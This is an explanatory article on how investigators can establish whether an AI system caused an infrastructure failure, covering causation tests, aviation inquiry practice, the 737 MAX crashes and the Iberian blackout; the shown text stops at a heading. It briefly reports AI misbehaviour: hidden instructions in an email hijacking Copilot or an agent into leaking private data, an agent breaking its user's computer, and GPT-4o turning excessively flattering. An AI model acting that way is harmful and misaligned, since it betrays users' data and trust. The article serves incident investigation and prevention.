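# Determining after the fact whether an AI system caused a large infrastructure failure

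## What it means to say that an AI system caused a failure

In investigations of accidents and intrusions, attribution is a reasoned finding that a given actor or system did something that caused or helped cause a failure. When a stock market crashes, a power grid fails or a communications network stops working, investigators may have to establish whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused the failure, contributed to it or had nothing to do with it. The US outages of November 2026 raised this question.

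Much of the infrastructure that can fail in this way already uses AI. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, describe its use for monitoring, predictive maintenance, anomaly detection and advice to operators. They also see a role for full automation where people are physically too slow, as in balancing the load on a grid within milliseconds. Investigators will therefore often find AI somewhere in a failed system, but its presence is little evidence that it caused the failure. They also need to establish what the AI system did and whether the failure depended on it.

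### Which software counts as AI

An algorithm is any set of steps that a computer follows, so people who blame "the algorithm" for a failure have not specified what kind of system they mean. A relay that opens a circuit breaker when the current passes a set level runs an algorithm, and so does a neural network that forecasts tomorrow's demand. Only the neural network is an AI system, meaning software that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, decisions or actions. The relay is fixed-rule automation, which carries out rules that people wrote in advance.

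The EU's AI Act makes nearly the same distinction. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) count two kinds of technique as inference: machine learning, where a system learns from data how to reach an objective, and reasoning from knowledge that experts have encoded. Independence from human control does not distinguish AI from other software, since a relay also acts without human input.

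The legal definition of an AI system gives odd results in borderline cases. The European Commission includes early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which applied rules supplied by doctors, but not a chess program that searches through moves with a hand-written scoring method. It also excludes a satellite network that uses machine learning to predict traffic and allocate power and bandwidth, partly because the network performs about as well as older methods. That may be a sensible way to assign legal duties, but it would be a poor reason for someone investigating a satellite outage to stop examining the software, because a learned forecast can go wrong in ways that nobody wrote down. The investigator needs to establish whether the behaviour came from inference or from a written rule.

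The evidence needed to explain a system's behaviour depends on whether it used a fixed rule or a learned model. With a fixed rule, an investigator can usually read the rule, reproduce the output from the recorded inputs, and trace the behaviour to whoever chose the threshold. A learned model has no such rule to read. Some models also keep learning in use, so the same input can produce different results over time, and a test of today's version may tell little about the version that was running when the failure occurred. Blaming AI for what a relay did misdirects the repairs, and the opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Many installations combine models and fixed rules. A model may propose a setting that fixed rules then check, or a model's poor forecast may leave a grid short of reserves, causing a relay to cut off the supply as designed.

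An AI agent is an AI system, today usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a control interface. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves the phrase "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that divide a task among themselves, while *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) treats the two terms as one. The latter paper also points out that an incident with an ordinary AI system may come down to a single input and output, whereas one with an agent stretches over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and readings from memory. The harmful command may therefore come long after whatever led to it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives a small example, in which an agent with remote access to its user's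 computer changed the system until the machine no longer worked.

### How AI can be involved

"AI caused it" covers several quite different stories. The examples below are invented, except where a source is named.

- The AI system issues the harmful command. A controller disconnects a group of power stations with no one's approval.
- It advises a person, who acts. A forecast shows ample reserves, and an operator lets a plant shut down for the night.
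- It writes or changes faulty code. A coding agent edits the configuration of a network's routers, and traffic stops.
- Someone uses it as a weapon. An intruder sets an agent to work on breaking into a utility.
- Someone attacks it or feeds it false data. Testers got private data out of Microsoft's Copilot assistant by hiding instructions in an email, as Ezell and colleagues recount.
- Many AI systems react alike. Trading models with similar training all sell on the same signal.
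- People react to something that AI found. A model discovers a serious software flaw, and operators take systems down in a hurry to fix it.
- AI is present but irrelevant. A utility forecasts demand with a neural network, the forecast is accurate, and a tree falls on a line.

A single failure can fit more than one of these. If an attacker feeds a controller false sensor readings and the controller then disconnects a power station, the controller was attacked and also issued the harmful command, and an account that leaves out either fact would mislead.

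The difference between commanding and advising can also be small. The European Commission treats a recommendation as a decision once something applies it automatically. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish systems that a person supervises and can override from systems that cannot proceed until a person approves. Where approval is required, the human choice is part of the causal chain, and the investigator has to ask what the operator would have done without the advice. An operator who had decided to shut down the plant before looking at the forecast was not acting on it.

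An AI system can also cause harm by failing to act. Sharma and Pursiainen list such errors of omission alongside errors of commission, in which a system acts when it should not. Identifying an omission requires a baseline for what the system should have done. Otherwise, if a controller's failure to act counts as a cause, the inaction of every other device that could have acted might count too. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, raises the same problem with a patient whom one doctor fails to treat, asking whether the ninety-nine other doctors who also did not treat him count as causes. In practice, investigators can use the system's specification or normal behaviour to establish what it was supposed to do before calling its inaction an omission.

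Investigators also need words for the place of an event in the sequence. The trigger is the event that set the failure going at that moment, and an amplifier is a process that turned a small disturbance into a large failure. Suppose that lightning hits a power line, a controller misreads the brief dip in voltage and disconnects solar farms across a region, and the grid collapses because a faulty forecast had left it short of reserves. The lightning is the trigger and the controller the amplifier. The forecast is a contributing factor, something that made the failure likelier or worse, whether or not the failure needed it. (Triggers and amplifiers will usually be contributing factors too.)

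In a case like this, the trigger may be the least informative part, since lightning often strikes power lines and grids usually survive it. Amplifiers matter especially in infrastructure because its parts depend on one another. Sharma and Pursiainen note that failures in electricity and communications often spread to other sectors, so a small fault in an AI system can have effects far from where it began.

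### Tests for a cause

To attribute a failure to an AI system is to claim that the system caused that particular failure. Showing that trading models can crash a market does not show that they crashed it on a given afternoon. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) calls the general claim type causality and the claim about a particular event actual causality. Lawyers make a similar distinction in cases about toxic substances. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, a substance can cause a disease without having caused a particular patient's case of it.

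The simplest test of whether an AI system caused a failure is the but-for test, which counts an act as a cause if the failure would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this as by far the dominant explicit test for factual causation in Anglo-American law on crimes and civil wrongs. The act need not be the only cause or the biggest one, and the other causes may be innocent or even unknown. By this test, even an assassin's great-grandmother caused the murder by having a child. Investigators therefore have to choose which of the many conditions necessary for the failure are worth reporting, and that choice depends partly on what they hope to prevent.

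The but-for test fails when there is more than one sufficient cause. In *Anderson*, a 1920 Minnesota case, a railway's fire and another fire both reached the plaintiff's property. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2022), the other fire alone would have done all the damage, so the railway's fire was not a but-for cause, but the railway was still liable. Without some such exception, two parties could both avoid liability because either one's actions would have been enough to cause the damage.

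The NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test deals with these cases. The legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré proposed the idea in 1959, and the legal scholar Richard Wright developed it. In *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (Wright, 2001), a condition contributed to an outcome if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that were together enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without it. If two fires merge and burn down a house, each contributed, because that fire, the dry fuel, the oxygen and the lack of rain were enough without the other fire, but the rest of that set was not enough without a fire. The colour of the arsonist's hair ribbon did not contribute, because no sufficient set needs it. A fire that arrived after the house had burned down did not contribute either, because it could not burn a house that was no longer there.

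Of Wright's cases, *Warren v. Parkhurst* (New York, 1904) is the most useful for AI. Twenty-six mill owners each let a trivial amount of sewage into a creek, and the combined stench ruined a property downstream. No single discharge was enough to do this, and probably none was necessary, so none would count as a cause under either the but-for test or a test of independent sufficiency. Under NESS each discharge counts, because it is necessary to a set that includes just enough of the others to cause the harm. The same problem arises when many trading models sell on the same signal. An investigator who removes one model at a time from a reconstruction of the crash may find that the market still falls every time, and wrongly conclude that the models played no part in it.

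Halpern objects to the NESS test because nobody has properly defined "sufficient". Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoned tea and the drinking look sufficient for her death, which would make Claire a cause of it. Wright answers that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison takes effect, but Halpern asks whether it must then also state that she had no immunity and received no antidote. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) addresses the vagueness by writing the test in formal equations and combining it with a but-for style condition. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, makes the more practical objection that reasoning from causal sets can make a defendant's conduct a cause when it was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. This objection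 matters most where a finding of cause leads directly to damages. A technical investigator can address much of it by reporting how large each contribution was.

The Halpern-Pearl account, which the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl first published in 2001, uses a model that lists the relevant variables, the values each can take, and equations for how each depends on the others. The candidate cause and the outcome must both have happened. The candidate must also pass a modified but-for test, in which the investigator removes it and checks whether the outcome goes away, and may hold some other variables fixed while doing so. Finally, the cause must contain nothing superfluous.

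A standard example shows why it helps to hold other variables fixed. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw is therefore not a but-for cause, though nearly everyone would call it the cause. Under Halpern's 2015 version, the modified definition, the investigator may hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw does not qualify, whichever variables are held fixed in this way. The earlier versions, from 2001 and 2005, give the same result, but they also allow the investigator to set other variables, within limits, to values they never had.

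All three versions identify every cause that the but-for test does, plus some that it misses. Halpern claims only that they are useful, not that he has proved any of them right, and a verdict always depends on the model used. Fischer (2024), in *Broken brakes and dreaming drivers*, points out that such methods help in law only if someone can supply a suitable model of the case. This is easier for infrastructure than for most legal disputes, because engineers already have equations for a power grid, though usually not for the AI system connected to it.

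### A grid that trips at 1,000 MW

Suppose a grid shuts down whenever it loses 1,000 megawatts (MW) of supply or more. An AI controller wrongly disconnects 600 MW and a storm knocks out another 700 MW, so the grid loses 1,300 MW and shuts down. It would have survived either loss alone, so the controller's error and the storm are both but-for causes of the shutdown. Every other test of causation gives the same result.

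If the storm instead knocks out 1,100 MW and the controller still drops 600 MW, the storm remains a but-for cause, but the controller does not, because the grid would have tripped even if the controller had dropped nothing. From this case on, the tests give different answers.

Under Wright's reading of NESS, the controller still counts as a cause. Its 600 MW and "at least 400 MW from the storm" form a set that is just sufficient for the failure, and the set is not sufficient without the controller. Wright insists that this is no verbal trick, because a storm that removed 1,100 MW did remove at least 400 MW. Halpern discusses the same structure with two polluters who discharge 15 and 13 units of effluent, where 14 are enough for injury. For him, whether the smaller discharge is a cause depends on which values the model allows, under NESS as well as the earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions. It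 is a cause if the larger polluter could have released 4 units, but not if that polluter could only have released all 15 or none. Storms vary in size, so a model with intermediate values seems natural for the grid, and in that model the controller is a cause.

Under the modified definition, the controller is not a cause. The storm's loss has to stay at its actual value of 1,100 MW, and with that loss fixed, removing the controller does not change the outcome. The controller is also not part of a joint cause, because the storm is a sufficient cause by itself.

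The table gives the verdicts on the controller, with a further case in which the controller and the storm each remove 1,100 MW.

| Supply lost | But-for | NESS, as Wright reads it | Halpern-Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | Halpern-Pearl, modified 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller 600 MW, storm 700 MW | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Controller 600 MW, storm 1,100 MW | Not a cause | Cause | Cause, if the model allows a storm loss from 400 MW to just under 1,000 MW | Not a cause |
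| Controller 1,100 MW, storm 1,100 MW | Not a cause | Cause | Cause | Part of a joint cause with the storm |

Courts have not settled the middle row either, where one factor is sufficient and a smaller one is neither sufficient nor necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that courts always impose liability for the big cause but treat the small ones inconsistently.

Two statements about the middle row are true under every test: the grid would have tripped without the controller's error, and the controller's error removed 600 of the 1,700 MW that were lost. An investigator can report both without choosing among the tests, and together they are more informative than a bare "cause" or "not a cause". Halpern and Hana Chockler have also proposed a score for such cases, 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of changes that would make the outcome depend on a given factor. In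 Halpern's example of an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other votes must change before any one vote is decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. The controller scores 1/2 in the grid's middle row because one change, a smaller storm, is enough, and the storm scores 1. The score measures dependence and leaves out how many megawatts each factor removed, so it can at best supplement the two statements.

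The example has so far left out timing, which can change the answer. If the storm took its 1,100 MW first, the grid was already down when the controller acted, so the controller, like Billy's rock, is not a cause under any of the tests. If the controller acted first and the storm then brought down power stations one after another, the grid went down when the storm had taken 400 MW. Without the controller, it would have held until the storm had taken 1,000 MW. The controller is then a but-for cause of the grid going down at that minute, though perhaps not of it going down that night. If the extra minutes would have let operators bring reserves on line, there might have been no blackout. An investigator therefore has to specify which failure needs explaining and establish the order of events before any of these tests can give a dependable answer.

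### Four questions that people run together

The claim that an AI system caused a failure raises four questions: whether the system acted, whether its act caused the failure, why it acted as it did, and who is responsible. Each question requires different evidence, but people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

Investigators determine whether an AI system acted by tracing the command, code or advice to its source. A command sent from an AI controller's account is weak evidence if a technician or an intruder could have used the same account. Investigators then use the tests above to determine whether the act caused the failure. An AI system can clearly malfunction without causing the failure, as when a controller disconnects 600 MW from a grid that has already blacked out. Conversely, a model that correctly reports a dangerous software flaw has made no mistake, but it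 may be a but-for cause of the outage that follows a rushed repair.

When AI is involved in a failure, the hardest question to answer is why the system acted as it did. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible reasons into system factors, such as training data or the developer's standing instructions; contextual factors, such as a misleading web page or a tool that fails; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. These usually form a chain. For example, a developer does not filter an agent's inputs, so hidden instructions in an email take over the agent, which then sends private data to a stranger. The reason can remain uncertain even when the behaviour is beyond dispute. After an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, OpenAI could only hypothesise that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination.

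Responsibility differs from causation because it depends on duties, on what people knew and on what they should have known. Halpern illustrates the difference with a firing squad of ten, in which one rifle holds live bullets and none of the marksmen knows which. Only the marksman with that rifle causes the death, but until someone learns who had it, each bears the same degree of blame, one tenth. Courts also separate causation from responsibility. They may decline to hold someone liable for a harm that would not have happened without that person's act, for instance because another person deliberately intervened. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, distinguishes natural causation from both legal responsibility and final liability. When infrastructure uses AI, more parties than usual may be responsible. Sharma and Pursiainen name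 the designers, the operators and the owners, and warn that handing decisions to autonomous systems makes their responsibilities harder to separate.

Technical investigators answer the first three questions and leave responsibility to courts, regulators and legislators. Their work can be useful even if one of the three remains unanswered. For example, they may establish that a controller cut off a city's power without learning why, and the grid's operator would have good reason to disconnect the controller while that question is open.

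## Setting up the inquiry and securing the evidence: the aviation model

Disconnecting a suspect controller may protect a grid, but it can erase the memory needed to establish what the controller did. Somebody has to decide within hours who controls the evidence and who may handle it. Civil aviation has had rules for this since 1951, when the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopted its first standards for accident inquiries. The current edition of those standards is *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024).

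### How an aviation investigation runs

Under Annex 13, the country where an accident happens must open an investigation, though it may delegate the work to another country. Its investigators must be independent of the aviation regulator, whose own decisions may be among the causes. Their sole objective is to prevent further accidents, and any proceedings over blame or liability must be separate. The country must also notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built, without waiting for all the details. Each may send a representative, with advisers proposed by the airline or the manufacturer, which is how Boeing's engineers come to help investigate a crash in Indonesia.

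The investigator-in-charge has unrestricted control over the wreckage and the recorders. Investigators must photograph or otherwise preserve anything that might disappear, and only qualified people may handle a recorder. Police and prosecutors often want the same evidence, so ICAO suggests that a judicial official carry the recordings to the laboratory. This keeps the recordings in official custody without delaying the analysis.

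In the United States, the operator is first responsible for preserving evidence. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) regulations (2022) require an airline to keep the wreckage, recordings and maintenance records until the board takes custody, and to retain its internal memoranda about the accident. The airline may move wreckage to rescue people, prevent further damage or protect the public, but should first sketch or photograph where things lay. Once the board has custody, it alone decides when and how anyone tests a part or extracts data.

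NTSB specialists usually spend four to ten days at the site, according to the board's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024). Each leads a group on one subject, such as engines, weather or air traffic control. The board has only about 400 employees, and its *The Party System* explains how it borrows expertise by naming airlines, manufacturers, unions and others as parties to the investigation. Parties may send technical staff to the groups, but no lawyers. They must tell the board about any internal review of the accident and share the findings, and a party that withholds information can lose its place in the investigation. Parties also may not publicly insist that their equipment played no harmful role.

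Each group writes a factual report, the parties check it for accuracy, and the board publishes it. The parties may then submit proposed findings, but only the board's staff do the analysis, and its five members vote on the probable cause, usually 12 to 24 months after the accident. This order lets people who disagree about the cause first settle what happened.

Annex 13 is less strict on this point than the American rules. It entitles the representatives of the countries of design and manufacture to attend deliberations about causes, and their advisers may take part under supervision. Those countries also receive the draft report and normally have 30 days to comment. If the investigators reject a comment, the country that made it can have it appended to the final report.

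Both systems try to keep the inquiry separate from court proceedings. The U.S. Code bars litigants from using any part of a board report in a civil action for damages, although the board's regulations let them use investigators' factual reports. Annex 13 restricts the release of cockpit recordings and witness statements, because people who expect their words to be used against them may stop talking to investigators.

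### What the recorders hold

Airliners carry two recorders. The flight data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours of measurements such as altitude, airspeed and the state of the autopilot. It must record at least 88 kinds of measurement, but the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Backgrounder* (2020) gives more than 1,500 for a new Boeing 737-800 and more than 2,800 for an Airbus A380. The cockpit voice recorder has four audio channels, one of which picks up alarms and background noise. Investigators can often work out the speed of an engine from these sounds alone.

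A flight recorder has to withstand an impact of 3,400 g, an hour at 1,100°C and 30 days under 20,000 feet of water. If it sinks, its beacon transmits for 90 days to help searchers find it. If the memory is damaged, technicians can repair it and install it in an intact recorder of the same model, or read the chips one at a time. Even then they need the manufacturer's software to reassemble the data. Investigators also have to put all the recordings on one clock. The NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)* describes how they use the time codes on air traffic control tapes to do this.

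Most American cockpit voice recorders keep only the last two hours of sound. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet arriving at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway where other aircraft were waiting, and flew over two of them before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials understood how serious this was, the recorder had overwritten the crew's conversation. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) cites 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which recorders overwrote their data, and says the same problem has hampered at least 14 more investigations since. The FAA, the US regulator, now requires recorders to keep 25 hours, but only on newly built aircraft, and estimates the extra cost at no more than about $5,200 per recorder.

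Recorders can also stop too early. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the recorders on the Jeju Air Boeing 737 that crashed in December 2024, killing 179 people, stopped four minutes before the end of the flight. In several accidents in the 1990s, recorders stopped because the aircraft lost power. Infrastructure has the same weakness if the machines that keep the logs depend on the failed grid for power or the failed network to send their records.

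### The Boeing 737 MAX

Investigators established that an automated control system was a cause of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019. The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was fixed-rule software, not AI. Boeing added it to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s in certain phases of flight, according to Flightradar24. MCAS used a reading of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the reading was too high while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down, for up to about nine seconds. A pilot could interrupt it with the trim switch on the control column, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switch.

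On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air MAX. The replacement's readings were off by 21 degrees, and the check after installation did not reveal the error, an Indonesian investigator told Antara News. On the next flight, the false reading set off both a stall warning and MCAS. The crew switched off the electric motor that drives the stabiliser and flew on to Jakarta. The next morning, the same aircraft took off with a different crew and crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes later, killing all 189 people on board, according to the ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*.

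The flight data recorder held the readings of both sensors, and the left was about 21 degrees higher than the right throughout. It also stored the pilots' commands to the stabiliser separately from the automatic ones, so investigators could see more than 20 automatic nose-down commands and the captain repeatedly countering them. Near the end, the captain handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived. Investigators could compare this with the previous evening's flight, when the crew had the same aircraft, faulty sensor and software but regained control once the stabiliser motor was off. The comparison is imperfect because that crew was different and had a third pilot in the cockpit to help.

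An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Soon after take-off, its left sensor jumped to about 75 degrees, while the right one read about 15. Ethiopia's preliminary report lists four automatic nose-down commands. The third had no effect on the stabiliser, apparently because the crew had switched off the motor. Later the motor had power again, and the same command, given a fourth time, moved the stabiliser. The aircraft then went into its final dive.

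The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, before investigators had analysed the recorders. It relied on satellite tracking, which showed a flight path like Lion Air's, and on wreckage that indicated how the controls had been set. The similarity between the flights was strong evidence of a shared cause, because the airlines, crews and maintenance histories were all different. The two sensors had probably failed for different reasons, but the same commands followed. Blaming a mechanic or crew would have required similar mistakes on both flights.

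Simulator tests helped explain why the crews had not coped. The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots responded when the stabiliser moved by itself, but had not simulated the false sensor reading behind the movement. Its test pilots so did not have to deal with a stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings at the same time. A US House committee later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator test and had called the result catastrophic. A panel of regulators from several countries also found that Boeing had never evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function in its certification submissions to the FAA.

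Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) summarises the nine contributing factors listed in Indonesia's final report. They included Boeing's assumptions about pilots, MCAS's reliance on one sensor, its omission from the manuals, the sensor's miscalibration, poor records of problems on the previous flight, and the crew's handling of the alarms. The chief investigator said, in Karmini and Mason's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, that the accident might not have happened if any one of the nine had been absent.

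Ethiopia's investigators instead gave a single probable cause, the "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs" from MCAS. American and French investigators objected that the report neglected the crew's performance, but did not dispute Boeing's role (AviationPros, *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, 2023). They also disagreed with Ethiopia about why the sensor had failed. The Americans thought a bird had probably struck it, while the Ethiopians blamed an electrical fault. Ethiopia left the American comments out of its final report, so the NTSB (2022) published them on its own website. Throughout these disputes, the investigators agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down, because the flight recorders had shown it.

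In an AI case, investigators would have had to rerun the inputs through the same model in the same configuration, because there would have been no written rule to check the recorded sensor reading against.

### One probable cause or several

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks it is a mistake to search for a probable cause. Any chain of events can be traced further back, so where an investigator stops is partly arbitrary, and it is often at the nearest human operator or broken part. This approach works poorly for software, which can contribute to a disaster without breaking, as MCAS did on the Boeing 737 MAX while working as its designers had specified.

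Leveson's alternative is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats an accident as a failure of control and not as a chain of failed parts. Every controller, whether a program, a pilot or a regulator, acts on a model of what it controls, and accidents happen when those models are wrong or when feedback is missing. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is her method for applying this after an accident. Investigators draw the whole hierarchy of control, from the equipment up to the company and its regulator. For each level they ask what it should have prevented, what it did, and why that seemed reasonable at the time. They then look for flaws that affect several levels, such as poor communication, and recommend changes. For the MAX crashes, investigators using CAST would examine what the FAA knew about MCAS as closely as how the pilots responded to it.

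The case for keeping probable causes is that they force investigators to commit to a judgment about what caused the accident. A CAST analysis can explain why an organisation let a bad controller into service without saying how likely it is that the controller caused the grid to fail. It also does not rank its findings, and two analysts may draw the control hierarchy differently. Probable causes are easier to compare across hundreds of accidents. The rules are also less rigid than the term "probable cause" suggests, since the NTSB may name more than one and Annex 13 accepts causes, contributing factors or both.

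Investigators who are asked whether an AI system caused a failure need to answer that causal question first. They can then use CAST to find out why the system was in a position to do harm and what to change. The two MAX reports suggest that a list of factors helps prevention more than a single cause does, provided the list includes a plain description of what the software did.

### Who should lead an AI inquiry

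In most cases, investigators who know the failed infrastructure should lead, with AI specialists working under them. They have to explain the failure as an electrical, financial or network event before anyone can tell whether an AI system contributed to it. Europe's association of grid operators, ENTSO-E, already has a version of this arrangement in its expert panel for investigating large blackouts.

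Sector specialists can overlook software, though. In Control Global's *Government and industry organizations’ gaps in understanding control system cybersecurity*, the consultant Joe Weiss argues that the NTSB repeatedly fails to recognise accidents involving control system failures as cyber incidents. One of his examples is the 1999 rupture of an Olympic Pipeline Company petrol pipeline, which killed three people. The dispute is partly about labels, since the board did conclude that operators could probably have prevented the rupture if their control computers had kept responding. Worryingly, he also reports that none of the computers' logs recorded a problem and that the backup system was not an exact copy, so nobody could reproduce the failure.

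It may also be unclear at first whether a crime occurred. In American transport accidents, the NTSB has priority over other federal agencies, but the police or the FBI take the lead if the event proves to be criminal, according to NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. An AI agent that shuts down part of a network might have malfunctioned, or an intruder might have been directing it, and the first day's evidence may fit both explanations. Investigators should handle all evidence from the start as if a court will need it, and agree in advance who takes over if signs of an attack appear.

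The developer may also be in another country. Under Annex 13, the country where an aircraft was designed may take part in the inquiry and must share the relevant information it has. An investigator looking into a blackout has no comparable treaty to invoke against a foreign AI company. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime lets one country ask another to preserve computer data quickly, but it exists for criminal cases. Operators can fill some of this gap by requiring access for investigators in the purchase contract.

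The 2024 edition of Annex 13 extends the annex to certain remotely piloted aircraft from 26 November 2026. Because these aircraft are controlled from elsewhere, the evidence under investigators' control includes the ground station and the data link. An AI inquiry must likewise cover at least the developer's servers and everything between them and the infrastructure.

### The first hours

Evidence about an AI system disappears at different speeds, so the order in which investigators collect it matters. The following sequence, adapted from aviation practice and ordinary computer forensics, would be reasonable.

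1. Tell the operator, the developer, the cloud provider and the suppliers of any connected tools to suspend all scheduled deletion. Anthropic's default in 2025 was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days, as Ezell and colleagues report, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. In those cases the operator's own records may be all there is.
2. Capture the memory of running machines before anyone restarts them. It may hold an agent's current context, its queued tasks and its temporary credentials, and a copy of the disk will not include these. Cloud platforms also replace faulty machines automatically and discard the old ones, so someone has to turn that off.
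3. Preserve the exact model. The name by which customers call a model may point to a newer version next week. The developer should set aside the weights (the numbers that the model learned in training), the standing instructions, the surrounding code, the filters and the settings. If the system learns while in use, the preserved copy must not.
4. Save what the system was looking at. This includes sensor feeds, forecasts, retrieved documents and the state of each tool. A web page that carried hidden instructions may be gone by the evening.
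5. Note how far each machine's clock is off before correcting it.
6. Compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the data, for every file. Log each transfer, and do the analysis on copies.

Some steps to preserve evidence conflict with restoring power. Aviation's rule about moving wreckage is a good guide because it puts people's safety first and requires only a record of what was disturbed. Engineers restoring a grid can write down each setting before they change it. If an agent may still be doing damage, they can often stop it and preserve what is in memory by cutting off its network access and revoking its credentials while leaving its machine switched on. If that would take too long, they should cut the machine's power and record the time.

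### Using the developer without letting it judge itself

Investigators will need the AI developer's help even more than air-crash investigators need Boeing's. The developer's staff may be the only people who understand the log formats or can run the model. But the developer also has a lot to lose from a finding against its system. Ezell and colleagues point out that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings and may not use the best methods of causal analysis.

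The party system is a workable way to divide the work between the investigators and the developer. The developer supplies engineers who had no direct part in the incident and who answer to the lead investigator. It also hands over its internal reviews, checks the factual report for errors and comments on the draft, but takes no part in deciding the cause. The investigators choose the tests, watch them run and keep the raw results. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues recommend secure access to the model, either on the developer's premises or through a special interface. An outside technical group can do some of this work, as METR did when it investigated incidents at Anthropic.

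The aviation analogy is weaker when a developer reruns its own model for investigators. An NTSB laboratory can read a recorder with the manufacturer's software and compare the result with radar tracks and wreckage, but investigators may have no independent way to tell whether the developer is running the same model that was in use during the failure. Someone other than the developer therefore needs to hold the hash of the weights from the first day.

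### Proposals for a permanent body

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016, modelled partly on the NTSB. European law has so far concentrated on reporting. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice asked them to describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause. Under this scheme the developer writes the analysis, which the party system was designed to avoid.

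The nearest American precedent is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 under an executive order. Its members came from government and industry, and it had no power to compel evidence. Even so, the board concluded in its 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. It also criticised the company for taking months to correct a public statement about the likely root cause, when Microsoft did not know how the intruders had obtained a crucial signing key.

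In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telecommunications companies. By contrast, Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board by statute, and its members serve five-year terms. An AI board would need to have similar protection, and the power to demand logs, before a developer or a government had reason to fear its findings.

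## Reconstructing a grid outage

Unlike AI investigators, grid investigators in Europe have a standing mandate, though they don't always have the power to obtain records. EU rules require a panel of experts to investigate every major blackout. The panel's hardest case so far began at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, when the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. Bialek (2026) reports in *Iberian blackout* that the collapse affected 55 million people and cut off more than 30,000 MW of supply.

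ENTSO-E set up the panel two weeks later. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the panel's 49 members came from grid operators, regional coordination centres and regulators, and its two leaders worked for the Austrian and Hungarian operators, whose grids had stayed up. Engineers from the Spanish and Portuguese operators also took part, much as a manufacturer's engineers help investigate an air crash. Like the NTSB, the panel established the facts before determining the causes. It published a factual report on 3 October 2025 and a final report on 20 March 2026.

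The panel's published root causes do not include an AI system, but the inquiry is still a good guide to how investigators build a causal account from scattered recordings and what they can do when recordings are missing.

### Voltage, frequency and reactive power

Frequency is the number of cycles that alternating current completes each second, 50 in Europe. It is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, and it falls when power stations supply less than customers use. An investigator can therefore use one good recording to estimate how much generation the whole grid lost.

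Voltage is more local. It depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. A long power line supplies reactive power when lightly loaded and absorbs it when heavily loaded.

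In Spain the voltage was too high. Many power stations were holding it down by absorbing reactive power. When some of them disconnected, the voltage rose, and protective relays disconnected others to prevent equipment damage, which raised the voltage again. This loop was the amplifier, in the terms used earlier.

### Putting the recordings in order

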